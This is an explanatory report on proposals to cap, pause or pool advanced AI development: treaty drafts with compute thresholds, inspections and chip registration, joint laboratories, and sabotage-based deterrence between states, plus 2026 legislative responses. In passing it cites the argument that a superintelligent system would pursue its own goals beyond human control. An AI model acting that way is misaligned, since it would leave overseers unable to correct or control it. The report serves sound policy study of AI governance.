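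The United States and China, the two leading powers, both joined the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, let the 2025 UN resolution pass, and made their own agreements in 2026. None of these texts gives an outsider the right to check anything. At least one of the two countries stayed out of each text that set a more demanding task for many countries. China did not join the one at Seoul, and neither country joined the Paris Call.

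Since 2023, governments have signed only the weaker kinds of agreement that have been proposed. These cover shared information, shared testing and a channel for warnings. None lets anyone refuse a model a licence or cap its training, and it is not yet known how many governments would sign an agreement that did.

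## Proposals to cap, halt or pool advanced AI development

Researchers have drafted agreements that go much further than anything governments have signed. One would pause individual projects that fail safety tests, and another would halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere. Some researchers propose moving advanced AI into a laboratory owned by several countries. Others think rival states could restrain each other without a treaty by threatening sabotage.

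### A treaty that pauses one project at a time

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Development would continue unless they determined that the model posed an unacceptable risk through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, in which case member states would have to make sure the developer paused.

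The proposal leaves unclear what should happen when the institutes cannot tell whether a model's risk is acceptable. It says they should be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but requires a pause only once they have determined that it is not. Such uncertainty would be common because the science of testing is immature. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

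Governments could instead require developers to prove that their models are safe, as operators must in some other dangerous industries. American regulators, for example, set a goal that a new nuclear reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they know a lot about how reactors fail, but nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for an advanced AI model.

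An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so members would also have to recognise each other's test results. China would have to trust an American institute to judge American models, and trust the US government to act on the results. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they leave enforcement to each state.

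They would let the institutes choose and revise the compute threshold. Their review found wide support for such thresholds but little agreement on the numbers. The table compares several proposals with two existing or former laws and with the halt agreement described below.

| Proposal or law | Rules start at (operations) | Only a joint laboratory may go above | Nobody may go above |
|---|---|---|---|
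| Miotti and Wasil | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> | – | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Bilge | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Trager and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | – | – |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10<sup>25</sup> | – | – |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | – | – |
| President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 10<sup>26</sup> | – | – |

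The highest proposed threshold for applying the rules, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, is 100,000 times the lowest, 10<sup>21</sup>. The halt proposal estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 18 hours to reach the lowest threshold and about 200 years to reach the highest. The lowest would affect many universities and small companies, while the highest would affect only a few of the richest developers.

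The leading powers would mainly give up the final say over whether a domestic project could continue. The treaty would also cover military and government models, which would probably make it much harder to accept than a civilian scheme. The United States and China would both have to join. The US government would probably need a new law to order pauses, although the suspension power in the proposed Frontier Act is close to the one needed.

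Companies would have to let in government testers, pay for audits of their security and risk management, and accept that an expensive training run might be paused partway through. Cloud providers would have to verify their customers' identities and report how much compute those customers used.

Individual countries could introduce the audits, cloud reporting and incident reporting without waiting for a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues especially emphasize incident reporting, because people may support strong measures only after seeing concrete harm. Australia's reaction to the OpenAI breach in 2026 is consistent with this.

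### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues go further, with a 15-article draft agreement that would stop AI from becoming much more capable. It sets the following limits on training, though they describe the numbers as guesses that need more study.

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| New model | Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Approved techniques only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
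| New model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

The limit on computing power for training new models is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not substantially improve them. The agreement's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

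Better algorithms would gradually weaken the compute cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit would match one that takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today. Progress can also come in jumps. The researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

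The draft therefore also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers train models outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Scientists could still develop AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling.

Scher and colleagues think these research rules are enforceable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But roughly 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the draft acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI without attracting much attention. The research rules are probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

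Because chips are easier to find than ideas, the draft would give each member 120 days to register every group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, and move it into a monitored site. After that, members would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips and would let inspectors follow new ones from the factory. The draft leaves smaller groups alone because a developer using 16 H100s would reach the 10<sup>22</sup> level in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level.

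#### Who would control it

The United States and China would form the agreement's first Executive Council, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues argue for starting with these two because if the United States stopped alone, it would gain only about six months. If both stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Together, the two governments could also pressure most others into joining.

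The veto weakens the inspections. Any member could ask for a surprise visit to a suspected site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by keeping inspectors at declared sites and giving both powers all the information the technical body collects. If China blocked a visit, the United States would also have good reason to suspect it, but suspicion is weaker grounds than proof for the next step, which may be an attack.

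Under the draft, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The council would judge afterwards whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it could face an attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would discourage withdrawal but might also deter governments from joining. A US senator might accept limits on American AI more readily than a duty to give up the country's chips if a future president wanted to leave.

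#### What it would take at home

Approval would be difficult in the United States. Congress would have to authorise the training ban, and companies forced to give up equipment could claim compensation under the Constitution. The limits on research might also conflict with freedom of speech. The nearest precedent is a 1946 law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether such secrecy is constitutional, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979.

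AI developers could keep selling their existing models but could not train the larger ones that investors are paying for. Nvidia could still sell chips to members but would need approval to design better ones. These losses would be much larger than those from the audits and delays that some companies now support.

Scher and colleagues also describe how the agreement could develop in stages, as a scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China have carried out parts of the first two stages.

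| Early step | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint declaration by the two leaders on responsible AI | Separate summaries; an unwritten understanding on military AI |
| No first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Not in the September summaries |
| Secure channel between senior officials | Announced, but not working by 16 November |
| Yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems | Not in the September summaries |
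| Advance notice of major training runs | Not in the September summaries |

Advance notice would be a useful next step because it would give inspectors something to check without restricting anyone. In the third stage, the two countries would negotiate the training ban and test the inspections. This stage would require much greater sacrifices than the earlier ones, so progress through those would be little evidence of whether the governments would go on.

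### A laboratory that several countries own

The best-known model for a joint laboratory is CERN, which 12 European countries founded in the 1950s. Its members share the costs according to national income. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. An AI laboratory of this kind would work alongside private companies without restricting them.

Governments could accept such a laboratory fairly easily. Members would contribute money, computing power and some researchers, and would have to check little beyond each other's contributions and the laboratory's security. They would need to approve a budget and probably a founding treaty, but the United States and China would not have to join. Companies might lose some staff to the laboratory but could use its research.

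In November 2025 the European Commission launched RAISE, a pilot that pools computing power, data and researchers for AI in science. It has a little over €100 million, far too little to compete with the leading companies.

An open laboratory does not slow anyone else down. If it built models as capable as the companies' best, it could make the race worse, since in the model by Armstrong and colleagues each extra competitor increases the pressure to cut corners on safety. CERN's openness would also be a problem, because a published recipe for a dangerous AI system, unlike a published method for detecting new particles, would help people who should not have it. A joint laboratory that studied only safety would avoid much of this difficulty.

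In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an exclusive form of pooling, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Member states would jointly run the world's only advanced AI laboratory and share the benefits. The proposal explicitly does not address whether banning everyone else from the same work is politically feasible.

The consortium would require the same monitoring of outsiders as a halt. Members would also have to monitor the laboratory itself, because one of them could steal the models or use what its scientists had learned there to start its own project. The United States and China would both need to join, and each would have to let the other's experts work on the world's most powerful AI. The leading companies would lose their main business, although some might become contractors.

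The Baruch Plan for atomic energy was similar, and it failed because the parties could not agree on who would give up what first. ITER, a joint fusion experiment, shows that the United States and China can belong to the same large scientific project, along with Russia, the EU and others. But when its members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to start up around 2016, and they now plan to begin research in 2034. ITER was also much easier to share because it gives no member a weapon or a decisive lead.

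Researchers disagree about whether a halt should make an exception for a joint laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues reject an exception, so an international project would face the same tests as any company under their treaty. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose. Delaying the project until then would give governments time to decide how to run it, but they would still have to agree on who would control the result.

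A consortium could begin with joint safety research and shared testing sites. Moving all advanced development into the consortium would be a much larger step, because the leading companies would first have to stop developing advanced AI themselves.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states might restrain each other without a treaty. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project. Knowing this, each government would hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

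The possible responses escalate. A state could start by spying on a project, then secretly sabotage a training run. If that was not enough, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre and finally fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think powerful states are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they propose that governments explain what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspections. They also want to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states.

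The leading powers would formally give up nothing, and no parliament would have to approve the arrangement, but each power would have to accept that its most important data centres remained vulnerable to attack. The United States and China would matter most, though any state able to carry out an attack could take part. Companies would risk foreign sabotage and might have to build in remote places. Governments could begin by announcing their limits and opening channels to discuss suspicious projects.

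The main difficulty is knowing when to act. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's dominance would do a state 100 units of harm, and that an attack would have a 60% chance of preventing it. If the attack carried 30 units of expected harm to the state, mainly because it might start a war, it would be worthwhile only if the rival's project had more than a 50% chance of success. By the time a government was that sure, the project might be nearly finished. If a deniable cyberattack carried only 6 units of expected harm, the threshold would fall to 10%, and the state might sabotage projects that posed no threat. The same policy could therefore produce too little action or too much.

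Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. Governments may not be able to tell how far a rival has progressed, because satellites can detect missile launches but not improvements in algorithms. An attack might also only delay the rival, whose developers could keep copies of their models in several places. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, raised similar objections and warned of escalation.

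Scher and colleagues cite Iran's nuclear programme as one of the precedents for attacks on dangerous technology. It supports both sides of the argument, because sabotage damaged the programme but did not end it. A computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, had destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges by 2010, yet Israel and the United States still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the United States or China.

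The threat of sabotage also does little to prevent an accident that neither country foresees, because neither would interfere with a training run that both thought was harmless. The threat could still help support an agreement. Scher and colleagues' draft relies on similar threats but adds limits on training, evidence from inspectors and a process for settling disputes before anyone attacks.

### Is a halt politically impossible?

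Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would not accept their proposal today. They wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so, but expected this to change if leaders understood the danger. They want a text ready by then and less demanding steps taken in the meantime.

A draft agreement prepared in advance would save time after a shock, but the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that understanding the danger may not be enough. To agree to an AI halt, leaders would need to believe specifically that superintelligence would endanger its owner as well as everyone else, rather than just fear AI in general.

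Supporters of a ban doubt that milder measures would be enough. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that testing models before release and controlling exports are far from sufficient, because a superintelligent system would pursue its own goals and people have no known way to control it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, says he wants governments to act before there is another serious warning.

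Scher and colleagues also argue that waiting would make control harder in practice. Before a dangerous model exists, governments only need to control training. Afterwards, they also have to control how people use it, which would require more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive technology will keep up, since some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may always cost less than defending against them.

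Critics of a ban reply that a weaker measure in force protects people better than a strong one that nobody adopts. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, would start with non-binding texts. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a moratorium would be hard to verify and enforce. These are good reasons to start with milder measures, but they do not show that such measures would be enough to control a superintelligent system. Supporters of a ban have not shown that governments could enforce one for decades.

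In the short term, the two sides can agree on incident reporting, chip tracking and better tests, which would help whether or not a halt followed. They disagree more sharply over whether to keep building more capable models while those measures are put in place.

### Power, lost benefits and permanence

A halt could put a lot of power in a few hands. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. The American and Chinese governments could also amend the agreement for all members, while the other members could only make recommendations. A government might also use the rules on chips and researchers to watch its political opponents.

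Scher and colleagues accept that a halt carries some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey its owners. If it is far off, a halt would create new powers long before the danger they are meant to prevent.

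The benefits lost to a halt are harder to judge. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a halt delayed it for 20 years. During the delay, 20 million people would die whom AI would have saved. If the halt also lowered by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that killed all 8 billion people, it would save 80 million lives on average. It would have to lower that chance by at least a quarter of a percentage point to save as many lives as it lost. People who think the risk is tiny, or that secret projects would continue anyway, could reasonably reject a halt on these numbers.

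The draft reduces the losses by allowing current models and narrow uses, but its restrictions have no end date and could last a very long time. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have spent years solving safety problems and broadly agree that their methods work. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

Because the United States and China would each have a veto, either could keep the limits in place after the other thought them unnecessary. A country that was behind in AI might have a reason to do so. Reviews every three years would not solve this, since neither country would have to accept the result. A later agreement could require the council to vote every few years to renew the ban, but the ban might then lapse because of an unrelated quarrel.

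### How politicians responded in 2026

Proposals to ban superintelligent AI have reached legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in September, describes efforts in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Prime Minister Burnham to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

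The American bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar is more detailed. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the bill's temporary pause would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The head of a new AI department would adjust that threshold every year. During the pause, companies could not train or modify those systems, or release any not already released.

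The permanent ban would cover AI that exceeds people at most mental tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Officials would struggle to apply that definition to a system that doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by treating any unauthorised training above their limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The American bill would also ban what Casar calls "AI building AI" and require the largest developers to obtain a federal charter, Scripps News reports. A company that broke the rules could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology for destruction. Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill.

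In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, urged Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. But they would need two-thirds of each house to overcome a presidential veto, and not all Democrats support a ban. Landes also notes that about 33 of roughly 45 local votes on data centres produced restrictions. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and infrastructure, so those results are weak evidence of support for stopping superintelligence.

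The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences before companies release new models, though it includes some national security measures. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. China has also rejected a slowdown. A halt would need both governments, and neither currently supports one.

Outside government, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. The signatories were self-selected, so their number does not show what most experts or voters think.

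Forecasts of whether governments will agree to a halt are much scarcer than forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Neither Scher and colleagues nor Scholefield and colleagues estimate how likely governments are to adopt their proposals. The closest large survey, conducted in 2023, covered the dangers of AI and questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. In answer to one question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. In the two-state example, a 10% risk from a single racing state would make restraint worthwhile, provided that each government believed the figure and trusted the other to hold back. The survey did not include the officials who would make that decision.
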